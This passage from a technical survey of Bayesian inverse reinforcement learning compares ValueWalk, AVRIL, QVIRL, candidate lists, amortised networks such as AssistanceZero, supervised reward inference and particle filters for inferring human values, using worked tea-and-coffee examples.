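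Suppose the observer knows two earlier customers, one with d = 1 who has tea on 73% of mornings and one with d = 3 who has tea on 95%. A candidate value of d = 2 is equally close to both, so the estimate is 84%, close to the true 88%. For d = 10, the second customer gets nearly all the weight and the estimate stays at 95%, although the true figure is above 99.99%. The estimated likelihood is almost flat beyond the known cases, so the posterior there has about the same shape as the prior. According to Bajgar and colleagues, this approach still works only for very small problems.

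### Sampling Q-values instead of rewards

Going from rewards to Q-values requires planning, but going from Q-values to rewards takes one step. Rearranging the definition of the Q-value gives

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − gamma × the average, over next states s′, of the largest Q(s′, b).

If starting a stew has a Q-value of 1.8, eating it tomorrow has a Q-value of 2, and the discount factor is 0.9, the reward for starting is 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0. ValueWalk (Bajgar et al., 2024) uses this shortcut. At each step it proposes a full set of Q-values, calculates the likelihood directly from them, and recovers the rewards to calculate their prior density.

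The designer's prior is a density over rewards, and the chain moves through Q-values, so the density needs a correction:

density(Q) = prior density(R) × det(I − gamma × P),

where P is the table of transition probabilities between state-action pairs when the person always takes the best next action. If the person stays in one state forever and has only one action, R = (1 − gamma) × Q. With gamma at 0.9, a range of Q-values 1 wide corresponds to a range of rewards 0.1 wide, and the determinant is 0.1. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving it out made little difference to the samples in practice.

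Because each step is now a simple formula, the algorithm can also calculate the slope of the posterior. It uses this slope in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that makes long moves towards plausible values instead of the small random steps PolicyWalk takes. The table shows the seconds needed per effective sample, which is the amount of sampling worth one independent draw from the posterior.

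| Method | Grid with 9 states | Grid with 36 states | Grid with 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.9 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.8 | 4.2 | 18 |
| ValueWalk | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

On the smallest grid, the posteriors from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk matched, as they should. The person in this grid always walked to a corner where the task ended. In some samples the corner had a positive reward, while in others it had a mildly negative reward and the person was escaping from worse states. The posterior for the reward of an obstacle next to the corner was strongly skewed, with a long tail of very negative values.

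ValueWalk suits priors that give every state its own reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of two features in a world with 100 states, the possible reward functions form a plane in a 100-dimensional space. Almost any random change to the Q-values produces a reward function outside this plane, where the prior probability is zero. PolicyWalk avoids this problem if it changes the two weights directly. This may be why *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used PolicyWalk for an environment with structured rewards and the faster ValueWalk for one with a separate random reward in every state.

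### Fitting a simple distribution

Even ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours on three standard control tasks, such as landing a simulated spacecraft. Variational inference is much faster because it fits an approximation to the posterior instead of sampling from it. The designer chooses a family of simple distributions, usually normal ones, and an optimiser searches for the member q closest to the posterior.

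The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q ‖ p), which is the average of log q − log p over draws from q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The posterior density includes the unknown evidence P(D), but the optimiser can reach the same answer without it by maximising

the average over q of log P(D | R) − KL(q ‖ prior).

The first term is higher when q favours reward functions that fit the demonstrations. The second is a penalty for departing from the prior.

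With a normal q and a normal prior, the penalty has an exact formula. If q has mean m and variance v, and the prior has mean m0 and variance v0, then

KL = ½ × [v / v0 + (m − m0)² / v0 − 1 − log(v / v0)].

An optimiser can evaluate this and its slope almost instantly. For five teas out of five and a normal prior with variance 2, the best-fitting q has a mean of 1.78 and a standard deviation of 0.93. The exact posterior has a mean of 1.78 and a standard deviation of 0.95, so q is a close approximation here.

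With a uniform prior, the penalty is infinite for every normal q, because a normal distribution always gives some probability to rewards outside the bounds. A designer who wants a uniform prior must therefore choose a different family for q. The penalty has an exact formula for an independent Laplace prior, but no simple one for a Cauchy prior or a mixture of several kinds of people. For the last two, the program has to estimate the penalty from random draws, which makes training slower or noisier.

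### AVRIL

Chan and van der Schaar brought variational inference to Bayesian IRL with AVRIL. One neural network gives the mean and variance of the reward in each situation, and a second gives a single estimate of the Q-values. The method trains both at once, by maximising the sum over recorded steps of

log P(a | s) − KL(q ‖ prior) + lambda × log q(Q(s, a) − gamma × Q(s′, a′)).

The first term uses the Boltzmann formula with the second network's Q-values. The expression inside the last term is the reward that those Q-values imply, and lambda sets how strongly the two networks must agree. Training requires no planning and takes minutes.

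Chan and van der Schaar use a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1, which they say they chose "for simplicity". They show that this prior adds half the square of the implied reward to the training loss. They describe this as encouraging sparsity, although a normal prior doesn't make any reward exactly zero.

On intensive-care records, AVRIL predicted doctors' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics at least as accurately as methods designed only for imitation. This is good evidence for its Q-values, but it says little about its uncertainty over rewards, which depends heavily on lambda. To see why, suppose the Q-values imply a reward of 0 at some step. The best mean for q is then 0, and the terms involving its variance v are

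½ × [(1 − lambda) × log v − v],

which is largest at v = 1 − lambda. When lambda is 0, the variance is 1 and the supposed posterior is just the prior. When lambda reaches 1, the variance falls to zero and the posterior collapses to a point. The number of times the observer has seen the person in this situation does not affect v, although the point of a posterior is that more evidence should narrow it.

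Bajgar and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2026, using a version of AVRIL that is given the environment's transitions. On a 3-by-3 grid with a very wide prior, the posterior reverted to the prior at a lambda of 0.1. At 0.2, its standard deviation was below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where the correct standard deviations were between 40 and 64. At 0.5, it was below 0.001 in eight states. The original AVRIL paper gives no guidance on choosing lambda.

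### QVIRL

AVRIL ties the rewards to a single estimate of the Q-values, which removes most of the uncertainty. Bajgar and colleagues designed QVIRL, published in August 2026, to avoid this loss while keeping the speed of variational inference. QVIRL fits a joint normal distribution to the Q-values. The correlations matter because an observer can be sure of the differences between Q-values and still know little about their overall level.

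QVIRL computes the reward distribution from the same one-step formula that ValueWalk uses. The formula contains the maximum of several Q-values, which is not normally distributed even when the Q-values are, so QVIRL uses a method from 1961 to approximate it with a normal distribution of about the same mean and variance. For two independent normal Q-values with mean 0 and variance 1, the maximum has mean 0.56 and variance 0.68. A simpler option is to use the distribution of the action with the highest mean, but in this example that would put the mean value of the next state at 0 instead of 0.56 and overestimate the current reward by about 0.5 when gamma is 0.9.

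Training minimises the loss

−(sum over recorded steps of log P(a | s)) + KL(q_R ‖ prior),

where P(a | s) is the Boltzmann probability averaged over the uncertain Q-values, and q_R is the resulting normal distribution over rewards. If q_R has mean m and covariance matrix S over n rewards, and the prior is normal with mean m0 and covariance S0, the penalty is

½ × [trace(S0⁻¹ S) + (m − m0)ᵀ S0⁻¹ (m − m0) − n + log(det S0 / det S)].

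This formula works for any normal prior, including one that links the rewards of different states, such as a Gaussian process. The average in the first term has no exact formula, so QVIRL uses another approximation there. It also takes the log of an average probability, whereas the standard objective averages the log probability. Because of these approximations, the method's accuracy has to be checked by experiment.

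### The test on 100 gridworlds

The main test used the 100 random 8-by-8 gridworlds mentioned earlier. The methods' prior was the normal distribution that had generated the rewards, with mean −1 and standard deviation 3. A simulated expert with a beta of 2 provided 5 demonstrations of length 5. Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL and AVRIL against a reference of 5,000 samples from ValueWalk.

| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
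|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Average log density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Return from planning with the mean reward (random policy 0, optimal policy 100) | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

Bajgar and colleagues chose the lambda for AVRIL that best matched ValueWalk on ten other grids, but AVRIL's intervals were still much too narrow. Planning with its inferred rewards did worse than acting at random. This is compatible with AVRIL's good results elsewhere, which came from acting on its Q-values.

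The interval figures alone are weak evidence for QVIRL, because an observer with a matching prior would reach 90% even without using the demonstrations. The log density is more informative. The prior alone would score about −2.52, so ValueWalk and QVIRL both learned something from the demonstrations, but not much per cell. That is reasonable, since 25 recorded steps can cover at most 25 of the 64 cells. AVRIL scored −7.57, so its posterior described the true rewards far worse than its prior did.

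The returns show more clearly that the demonstrations helped and that QVIRL is close to the reference but doesn't match it. QVIRL's predictions of the expert's choices also differed noticeably from ValueWalk's.

### Larger tasks and remaining limits

On the simulated spacecraft and a highway driving task, QVIRL reached expert-level performance with fewer demonstrations than the other methods, and its results varied less between runs. Every method reached expert level with 15 demonstrations on the spacecraft or 3 on the highway. Training took between 2 and 15 minutes on one processor core.

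Bajgar and colleagues also trained QVIRL on raw images from two Atari games, using 20 recordings of an expert program for each. In Pong it scored 19.7, compared with 20.0 for IQ-Learn, a leading imitation method that gives no posterior, and −5.2 for AVRIL. In Space Invaders, QVIRL scored 701, IQ-Learn 740 and AVRIL 658. QVIRL gave the expert's moves in new recordings a higher probability than the other methods did, with an average log-probability of −2.09 in Pong and −5.19 in Space Invaders. Both games have six actions, so if these are averages per move, uniform guessing would score higher, at −1.79, which means QVIRL was still overconfident about individual moves even though it played well.

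In another experiment, the learner chose the starting states for new demonstrations to learn as much as possible about the rewards. QVIRL did nearly as well as ValueWalk over 30 requests on the gridworlds, while AVRIL stopped improving after about 10. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports similar trouble with a variational method, whose uncertainty estimates were too unreliable for choosing what to request.

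QVIRL also needs a value for beta. Bajgar and colleagues deliberately gave it wrong values and found that somewhat underestimating the expert's reliability did less harm than overestimating it. With few demonstrations, an underestimate even worked better than the true value.

The large tasks had no reference posterior, so they tested performance but not whether the uncertainty was accurate. All the demonstrators were programs that chose according to the Boltzmann model. QVIRL's normal distributions also can't reproduce skewed posteriors like the one for the obstacle.

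### How convenience shapes the prior

Each algorithm needs something different from the prior, and this limits the designer's choice.

| Algorithm | What it needs from the prior | Priors that cause difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | The ratio of two densities | Few, though only the uniform has a proof of fast convergence |
| ValueWalk | A density and its slope | Priors restricted to a few features or with rewards of exactly zero |
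| AVRIL | A KL penalty for each reward separately | Uniform priors and priors that link states |
| QVIRL | A KL penalty for all rewards jointly | Uniform priors and mixtures |

A sampled prior, such as a folder of house designs, provides none of these quantities, so it needs different methods. Among priors written as formulas, normal priors suit the methods in the table best, and researchers often use them even where there is little reason to think that people's values are normally distributed. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) extended AVRIL to learn from comparisons, ratings and interruptions as well as demonstrations, and kept AVRIL's standard normal prior. On small grids, the extended method took about 5 seconds, while Markov chain sampling took about 155 seconds.

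For more complex tasks, a designer can put more knowledge into a normal prior through its kernel. For the Atari games, Bajgar and colleagues built a kernel that compares patches of the image, movement between frames and the overall layout, and chose its weights by hand for each game. For the spacecraft and the highway, they set the initial spread of the prior to match the known size of the rewards and adjusted the kernel during training. A designer learning a real person's values would not know that size in advance.

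Many variational methods also multiply the KL penalty by an adjustable weight. MAVRL does this, as does QVIRL in tasks with too many states to list. In the standard objective, a weight of 2 has the same effect as counting each demonstration as half a demonstration. The weight is therefore part of the assumption, along with the designer's stated prior, because it determines how much evidence is needed to overcome that prior. Baur and colleagues report stable performance over a broad range of weights, but they mainly measured how well the resulting policies performed, and a policy can perform well even if the uncertainty behind it is wrong.

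The choice of q can also make the posterior too narrow. For speed, many methods fit a separate normal distribution to each reward or weight and ignore correlations. Under the independent normal priors for tea and coffee, breakfasts contain no evidence about the sum of the two rewards, so its variance should stay at 2. After 48 teas out of 50, the observer knows the difference fairly well, which makes the two rewards strongly correlated. Without correlations, q can give the difference a small variance only by giving both rewards small variances. The variance of the sum then falls to roughly 0.5, so the observer wrongly appears to have learned about the sum.

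Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use separate normals of this kind to infer the objectives of language models. They start with an independent normal prior on the weights of text features, and compare the outputs of a model trained to be less toxic with those of the original. They use each round's posterior as the prior for the next, and treat a shrinking posterior as evidence that the ambiguity is being resolved. Some of that shrinkage could come from leaving out correlations between the weights, and any false certainty from one round carries into the next round's prior.

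## Giving the prior as a set of sample values

The easiest way to use a folder of house designs as a prior is to treat the samples as the only values the person could have.

### A finite list of candidates

Suppose the observer has a list of candidate reward functions. The observer gives each candidate a starting weight, multiplies that weight by the likelihood of the demonstrations, and divides by the total:

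P(R_k | D) = weight_k × P(D | R_k) / sum over all candidates j of weight_j × P(D | R_j).

The observer applies Bayes' rule by summing over the listed candidates instead of integrating over all reward functions. It solves one planning problem per candidate before any demonstrations arrive. After that, each update takes only a few multiplications and doesn't require a Markov chain or a density.

*Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013) uses lists of this kind to decide what to ask a demonstrator next. In each state, the method adds up the weights of the candidates that favour each action. It then asks for a demonstration in the state where the largest of these totals is smallest, because that demonstration will rule out the most candidates.

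The number of answers needed provably grows only with the logarithm of the length of the list, if the list contains the true reward function and the observer overestimates how often the demonstrator makes mistakes. Suppose there are two actions, the demonstrator errs 10% of the time, and the observer assumes 20%. In the most favourable case, the bound guarantees a 95% chance of picking the right candidate after 99 answers if the list has 500 candidates, and after 180 answers if it has a million.

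In practice the method needed far fewer answers. With 500 candidates, it took about 10 answers to identify the right one in a driving simulation with 16,875 states. It took about 20 in a maze with only 900 states, possibly because nearly all the rewards there were zero and many candidates led to similar behaviour.

Melo and Lopes describe drawing the list from the designer's prior and then setting each candidate's starting weight in proportion to its prior density, which counts the prior twice. Values with a high density already appear more often among the draws, so the draws should have equal weights. If the prior is normal with variance 2, the extra weighting turns it into a normal prior with variance 1. Weighting by density is correct only if the designer spread the candidates evenly over the range.

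### When the true value is missing from the list

The tea and coffee example shows the main danger of a list. In that example, d is the reward of tea minus the reward of coffee, and beta is 1. Suppose the designer lists −1, 0 and 1 as the candidate values of d and gives them equal weights.

| Candidate d | Probability of tea | Posterior after 5 teas of 5 | Posterior after 48 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
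| −1 | 27% | 0.006 | about 10^−20 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.129 | 0.00000004 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.865 | 0.99999996 |

The result for the short record is reasonable. The longer record fits a d of about 3 best, but the posterior puts all but about 4 parts in 100 million of its probability on d = 1. This near-certainty shows only that 1 explains the record better than 0 or −1 does. More mornings of the same kind make the problem worse, because each one multiplies the odds of 1 over 0 by about 1.4.

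Under the normal prior with variance 2, the MAP estimate for the same record was 2.64, which corresponds to tea on 93% of mornings. The difference would matter if making tea came to require extra effort worth 2. The observer with the list would then expect tea on 27% of mornings, while a person whose d is really 3 would still choose it on 73%.

Melo and Lopes always put the true reward function on the list in their experiments, so they never tested what happens when it is missing. Their choice model also makes a list easier to complete. They assumed that the demonstrator picks one of the best actions 90% of the time, however much better it is than the others. The predicted behaviour is then the same whether d is 1 or 3, so the three candidates cover every possible case: tea is better, coffee is better, or they are equally good. The same list would be badly incomplete under a choice model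 in which the size of d affects behaviour.

The problem is visible in the likelihoods but not in the posterior, because dividing by the total removes any sign of how poorly all the candidates fit. A person with a d of 1 would take tea on 48 or more mornings out of 50 only about 3 times in 100,000.

### Reserving some probability for other values

A simple fix is to reserve a small share of the prior for values not on the list. Suppose the designer divides 95% of the prior among the three candidates and spreads the other 5% over a normal distribution with variance 2. After five choices of tea, the normal distribution holds 8% of the posterior. After 48 choices of tea out of 50, it holds 99%.

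The shift comes from the evidence, which is the average likelihood of the record under each part of the prior. For the longer record, the evidence is about 1,500 times higher under the normal distribution than under the list. Multiplying this ratio by the starting odds of 5 to 95 gives odds of about 79 to 1 in favor of the normal distribution. The table shows the predicted probability of tea the next morning, averaged over each posterior.

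| Prior | After 5 teas of 5 | After 48 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| List of −1, 0 and 1 | 70% | 73% |
| Normal, variance 2 | 82% | 93% |
| 95% list, 5% normal | 71% | 93% |

With little data, the mixed prior gives almost the same results as the list alone, which is what the designer wants if the list reflects real knowledge. Probability shifts away from the list only when the demonstrations contradict every candidate on it.

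Another option is to widen each candidate into a narrow bell curve. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the MAP estimate for the longer record moves from 1 to 2.0, which corresponds to tea on 88% of mornings. This helps if the true value is near a candidate, but curves this narrow still keep the estimate below 3.

The designer could also make the list longer, which works well when one reward is unknown but soon fails as the number of unknown rewards grows. Suppose a candidate is useful only if each unknown reward falls in the right tenth of the prior. Out of 500 random draws, about 50 will qualify if there is one unknown reward, 5 if there are two, and probably none if there are four. A list for a task with many independent rewards will therefore almost never include a good candidate, unless the designer can propose candidates after seeing the record.

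Even the 5% repair is of little use for house designs. The obvious fallback formula treats every block as independent and random. It gives every possible house some probability, but the blocks already in place then provide no information about the rest, so an assistant relying on it would learn about each block only when the player placed it.

### Training a network to do the inference

A neural network can use the regularities in a collection of samples without being limited to those samples. In amortised inference, a program creates many cases with known values and trains a network to recover those values from behaviour. The network can then estimate a new person's values almost immediately.

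The tea example shows why this approximates Bayes' rule. Suppose the program repeatedly draws d from the list of −1, 0 and 1, simulates five mornings for someone with that d, and trains a network to predict d from the record. Of the simulated records with five teas, 86.5% come from people whose d is 1. If the network's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true d, its average penalty on these records is lowest when it gives d = 1 a probability of 86.5%. This matches the earlier posterior probability, but the program only had to draw values and simulate behaviour, without evaluating the prior or the likelihood.

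Training a network on simulated behaviour makes it possible to use a prior that exists only as a set of sample values. Errors in the posterior can then come from the sample values, the simulated behaviour, or imperfect training of the network.

### Predicting a house block by block

Laidlaw and colleagues took the houses for the Minecraft game described earlier from a project in which participants could build any house they liked. A simulated player builds one of these houses while the assistant watches and helps. The assistant's network reads the history of the game and gives a probability to each of ten block types at every position in an 11-by-10-by-10 grid. As in the tea example, the network's penalty during training is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true house.

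The assistant uses these probabilities to plan. A correct block earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1, so placing a block with a 70% chance of being correct earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. (The printed reward formula has the opposite sign, which would reward mistakes.) The assistant compares many possible sequences of actions using a search method from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go. The rules and scoring of those games are known, but here the player's next action and the reward both depend on a house hidden from the assistant. AssistanceZero therefore searches using the network's predictions of the player's actions and of the house.

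Predicting each position separately is a substantial simplification, and the predictions don't provide a usable density for whole houses. Suppose each house has 100 wall blocks, and half the houses have stone walls and half have wooden ones. Before the player has done anything, the best prediction for each wall block is 50% stone and 50% wood. Multiplying these probabilities gives an all-stone house a probability of about 1 in 10^30, the same as any particular mixture of stone and wood, although half the houses are all stone.

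The network's predictions are still useful for planning because the total reward is a sum over blocks, so the average value of placing one block depends only on the probabilities at that position. The network also updates its predictions as the game continues, so a single wooden block placed by the player can change them for the entire wall.

The assistant evidently needs the player's past actions to work out what the player is building. A version of the network that saw only the current state of the game contributed −0.6% of the house on average, while the full version, which has memory, contributed 25.2% in the same comparison.

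### Overfitting to recent houses

Laidlaw and colleagues found that the part of the network that predicts the house tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently. In Bayesian terms, its prior shifted towards these houses, although the designer meant every house in the collection to count equally.

To correct this, they added a penalty for moving away from earlier predictions. When the program stores part of a game for training, it also stores what the network predicted at the time. The penalty is the KL divergence between the network's new prediction for the same history and the stored one, multiplied by a weight that rises from 0 to 30 during training.

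With the penalty, the assistant built 25.2 ± 4.6% of the house, compared with 18.1 ± 5.1% without it, and the player needed 154 actions instead of 167. The penalty probably helps, but the uncertainty ranges for the assistant's share overlap, so this comparison can't establish by how much.

### Results with simulated and real players

The main comparison used 1,000 games with houses the assistants had not seen in training. The simulated player imitated recordings of real people. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learns which actions earn reward without separately predicting the house.

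| Assistant | House completed | Player's place and break actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

All the assistants trained on houses from the same collection, so a realistic sampled prior was not enough by itself. Training the best PPO assistant to also predict the house lowered its share from 7.2% to 2.8%. Predicting the house seems to have helped only when the assistant could plan with the prediction.

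A second comparison used a simulated player that combined imitation with planning and built houses at about the speed of real people. AssistanceZero reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179 and built 26% of the house. Two assistants trained by imitation saved the player only four or five actions. One was trained to predict the player's actions from 10,000 simulated games on houses from the collection, with the goal hidden. The other was the same model trained further on recordings of a human assistant.

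Laidlaw and colleagues then recruited 16 people, who each built the same house five times. After a practice build, they built it alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone.

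Participants were particularly impressed by how it responded to corrections. If they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often broke the rest. A prior over whole houses makes this possible, because a wall that is too high in one place is probably too high along its whole length.

The study gives good evidence that a sampled prior can work for new examples of the same kind. It doesn't test what happens when someone wants a house unlike those in the collection, because each participant copied a house from the held-out part, displayed in the game as a transparent blueprint. A person with their own idea of a house might want one to which the network assigns almost no probability.

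### Learning from pairs of behaviour and reward

AssistanceZero needs a simulated player to produce behaviour for each goal. A designer who already has recordings of people whose rewards are known doesn't need one. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network directly on pairs of recorded behaviour and known reward, and makes no assumption about how people choose.

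For each training task, the method needs recorded behaviour and a set of states labelled with their rewards. One network compresses the behaviour into a list of 256 numbers. A second network takes those numbers and a state, and predicts that state's reward. The labelled states can include ones the person never visited in the recordings. Training minimises the squared difference between predicted and true rewards.

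The posterior mean is the prediction that minimises the average squared error. In the tea example with three candidates, the mean after five teas is 0.865 × 1 + 0.129 × 0 + 0.006 × (−1), or about 0.86. A network trained on enough simulated customers would return 0.86 for that record, but not the probabilities behind it.

Schwarzer and colleagues proved that, as the number of training tasks grows, the predicted rewards converge to the posterior mean in every state. They also proved that planning with these predictions comes to earn the highest expected reward possible given the behaviour. The second result follows from the first because, as with the centroid of a feasible set, the policy that does best on average is the optimal policy for the average reward function. The theorem has several conditions:

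- the states and actions form bounded, well-behaved spaces, and total rewards are bounded;
- the family of networks is smooth enough and contains the posterior mean;
- training finds the best network in that family;
- the labelled states cover the whole environment;
- new people and their behaviour come from the same distribution as the training examples.

No one can guarantee that training finds the best network, though in practice a good one may be enough. The last condition is harder to meet when the subject is human values. It defines the prior as the training collection, and the theorem guarantees the right answer only for people drawn from that prior. If new people have different values, or express the same values differently, the guarantee no longer applies.

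### Gestures and the amount of data

Learning the link between behaviour and reward from examples has a clear advantage when people show what they want without doing it. Schwarzer and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to carry an object to a target. In the demonstrations, the arm reached towards the target without touching the object. An observer using the Boltzmann model would probably conclude that the demonstrator wanted an empty gripper at the target.

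Each method's score measured how much closer the object came to the target, from 0 for no progress to 1 for staying at the target throughout. A robot that planned with the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one that had the true rewards. Three imitation methods scored zero or slightly below. The supervised method could draw on 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled states, whereas the imitation methods learned each task separately. A program produced all the gestures, so the result shows that the method can learn to use an indirect signal, but not that it would work with gestures from real people.

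Another test measured how many examples the method needs. The first task was to reach a target, and the second was to carry an object there. In the demonstrations, the arm circled a point opposite the target, so copying it would lead the robot to the wrong place. With the true rewards, robots scored 0.96 on the first task and 0.90 on the second.

| Training tasks | Reaching, 100 labelled states per task | Reaching, 10,000 | Carrying, 100 | Carrying, 10,000 |
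|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 320 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| 1,280 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

Each training task is one draw from the prior, so the rows show how results change as the sample grows. Adding tasks can help more than adding labels. For reaching, 1,280 tasks with 100 labels each scored higher than 80 tasks with 10,000 labels each, although the second set had over six times as many labels in total. The carrying results suggest the same pattern, but they vary too much between runs to be conclusive.

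A designer who knows more about the form of the reward can use fewer examples. Schwarzer and colleagues also trained a network to predict only the three coordinates of the target, and used a ready-made program to move the arm. With 80 tasks, this method scored 0.93 on reaching and 0.76 on carrying. It restricts the prior's support to reward functions with a single target position, which was correct for these tasks. For most human values, no one knows a short list of numbers that would describe them completely.

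The method's failures came mostly from gaps in the labelled states. When a robot explored a region without labels, the predicted rewards there were sometimes wrong, and the robot could settle on behaviour that scored well only because of the error. Collecting more demonstrations would not fix this, because they identify the person's goal, but the network learns what that goal implies in each state from the labels.

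### What a mean leaves out

A posterior mean is enough for choosing a plan if the system will learn nothing more before acting, but not for deciding whether to ask a question first. Suppose half of a café's customers have a d of 3 and half have a d of −3. The mean for a customer with no record is 0, the same as for a customer who is known to like both drinks equally. Asking would be very useful for the first customer and pointless for the second, but a network that returns only the mean returns 0 for both.

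A second network, trained the same way to predict the square of the reward, could supply some of the missing information. It would converge to the posterior mean of the square, and subtracting the square of the first network's output would give the variance. For the three candidates after five teas, the variance is 0.871 − 0.859², or about 0.13, so the standard deviation is about 0.36. The variance would still not show how uncertainty about one state relates to uncertainty about another.

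AssistanceZero keeps more of the posterior because it predicts a probability for every block type at each position. These probabilities distinguish a wall that is certainly stone from one that could be stone or wood. However, Laidlaw and colleagues mainly measured how much the assistant helped, and they do not report whether blocks with a predicted probability of 70% were correct 70% of the time.

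### Known rewards in the likelihood

KD-BIRL, the kernel-density method described in the last section, also uses training tasks with known rewards, but only to estimate the likelihood, which it does with a weighted average of the behaviour in those tasks. The prior is a separate formula. For small gridworlds, Mandyam and colleagues used a uniform prior from 0 to 1 on each cell's reward.

Keeping the training tasks separate from the prior preserves the prior's support. In one test on a four-cell grid, the true reward was 1 in the fourth cell and 0 elsewhere. One training task had a reward of 1 in the first cell, and the other had it in the second. A prior containing only these two reward functions would have excluded the true one, which remained possible under the uniform prior.

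The known rewards limit the method in another way. It uses a bell-curve weighting, with a width parameter h, so the weight on training task j relative to the first task is proportional to

exp(sum over cells s of R(s) × (R_j(s) − R_1(s)) / h).

The candidate R affects the likelihood only through these sums. K training tasks give K − 1 sums, so the demonstrations can provide information about at most K − 1 combinations of rewards. The only combination in the four-cell grid is the first cell's reward minus the second's. The posterior for the other two cells should therefore equal the uniform prior, however many demonstrations the observer has. Mandyam and colleagues report a posterior concentrated around the true rewards, which the printed formula can't produce for those two cells. Their program may differ from the formula.

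The limit matters less when few numbers describe the reward. In a simulation of treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, three features compressed from 46 patient measurements and the treatment described the reward. With four training tasks and only three unknown weights, the tasks could in principle provide information about every weight.

In the same simulation they compared KD-BIRL with a version of AVRIL whose normal prior had the mean and variance of the training rewards. KD-BIRL generally led to smaller losses when there were fewer than 1,000 recorded steps from the new task, and its results varied less. This is weak evidence against putting known rewards into the prior, because a single mean and variance for all situations leaves out nearly all the information in the training tasks, including which rewards tend to be high together.

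As in other tests of explicit priors, the prior seems to have been chosen using knowledge of the true rewards. In a 10-by-10 grid with two unknown weights, the normal prior had mean 0 and variance 1 when the true weights were −1 and 1, but mean 0.5 and variance 0.5 when both true weights were 1.

### The people behind the samples

A collection of samples includes structure that nobody could write down. It is also easier to judge than a formula in one respect, since anyone can look at 20 houses and say whether they seem realistic, while few people could do the same with a density over a thousand block positions.

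The collection also reflects how it was gathered. The Minecraft houses came from people who agreed to take part in a study and were told to build a house. Designs had to fit within 9 by 8 by 8 blocks for the game, so Laidlaw and colleagues shrank houses of up to twice that size, which can remove details that mattered to the builder. Each of these decisions changes what the assistant expects, though none was meant to describe what people value.

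Collections that pair behaviour with known rewards are also biased, because they can include only goals that someone was able to label. Labelling is easy in simulated tasks. For medical decisions, Mandyam and colleagues suggest taking the aims of treatment from doctors' notes. These are a sensible source, but a doctor may write down the main aim and omit others, such as sparing the patient discomfort, and a system trained on those labels would then learn to omit them too.

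If the designer knows how the collection differs from the people the system will serve, reweighting can correct part of the bias. Suppose 10% of the houses have flat roofs but 30% of future players will want one. Each flat-roofed house should then get a weight of 0.3 / 0.1 = 3, and every other house a weight of 0.7 / 0.9 = 0.78. Reweighting reduces the effective sample size because a few houses now count for more. Here, 1,000 reweighted houses are equivalent to about 690 equally weighted ones, using the usual formula of the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Reweighting can't help players who want a kind of house that nobody in the study built, because the collection has no samples of it to reweight.

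## Generating candidate values when no list can hold them

A system must generate new candidates to help a player who wants a house unlike any in the collection. It must do the same whenever the possible goals are too many or too varied to list, such as everything a person might want from an evening in the kitchen. A generator can propose candidates while the person acts. It may be a small statistical model that completes partial words, or a large language model, which is a neural network trained to continue text. The system then uses Bayes' rule to filter the proposals by how well each one explains the person's behaviour.

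### Propose, weight, resample

The standard algorithm for this is sequential Monte Carlo, also known as a particle filter. It keeps a small collection of weighted candidates and updates the collection after every action. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, use this version:

1. Propose N new candidates, using the latest action as a hint.
2. Give each new candidate g the weight P(g) × P(all actions so far | g) / Q(g), where P(g) is its prior probability and Q(g) is the probability that the generator would propose it.
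3. Multiply the weight of each older candidate by the probability of the latest action under that candidate.
4. Draw N candidates from the whole collection in proportion to their weights, and merge duplicates.
5. Wait for the next action and return to step 1.

Suppose someone spelling a word with a tower of lettered blocks puts "i" on top of "nk", and the generator completes "ink" to "pink". Then they put "t" on top of the "p" block. Someone spelling "pink" would have no reason to cover the "p", so "pink" loses weight and will probably be dropped at step 4. The generator alone would keep producing "pink", because the blocks still spell "ink".

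Resampling saves computation, but it can discard the correct candidate. With N at 10, a candidate with 2% of the weight has an 82% chance of disappearing at step 4. Later evidence can't restore it unless the generator proposes it again.

### Defining the prior or only searching

A designer may define a goal's prior probability as the probability that the generator produces it. The generator is then a sampled prior that never runs out of samples, and any bias in the generator is also a bias in the prior. Because the prior P(g) equals the proposal probability Q(g), the two cancel, and each proposal is weighted by its likelihood alone.

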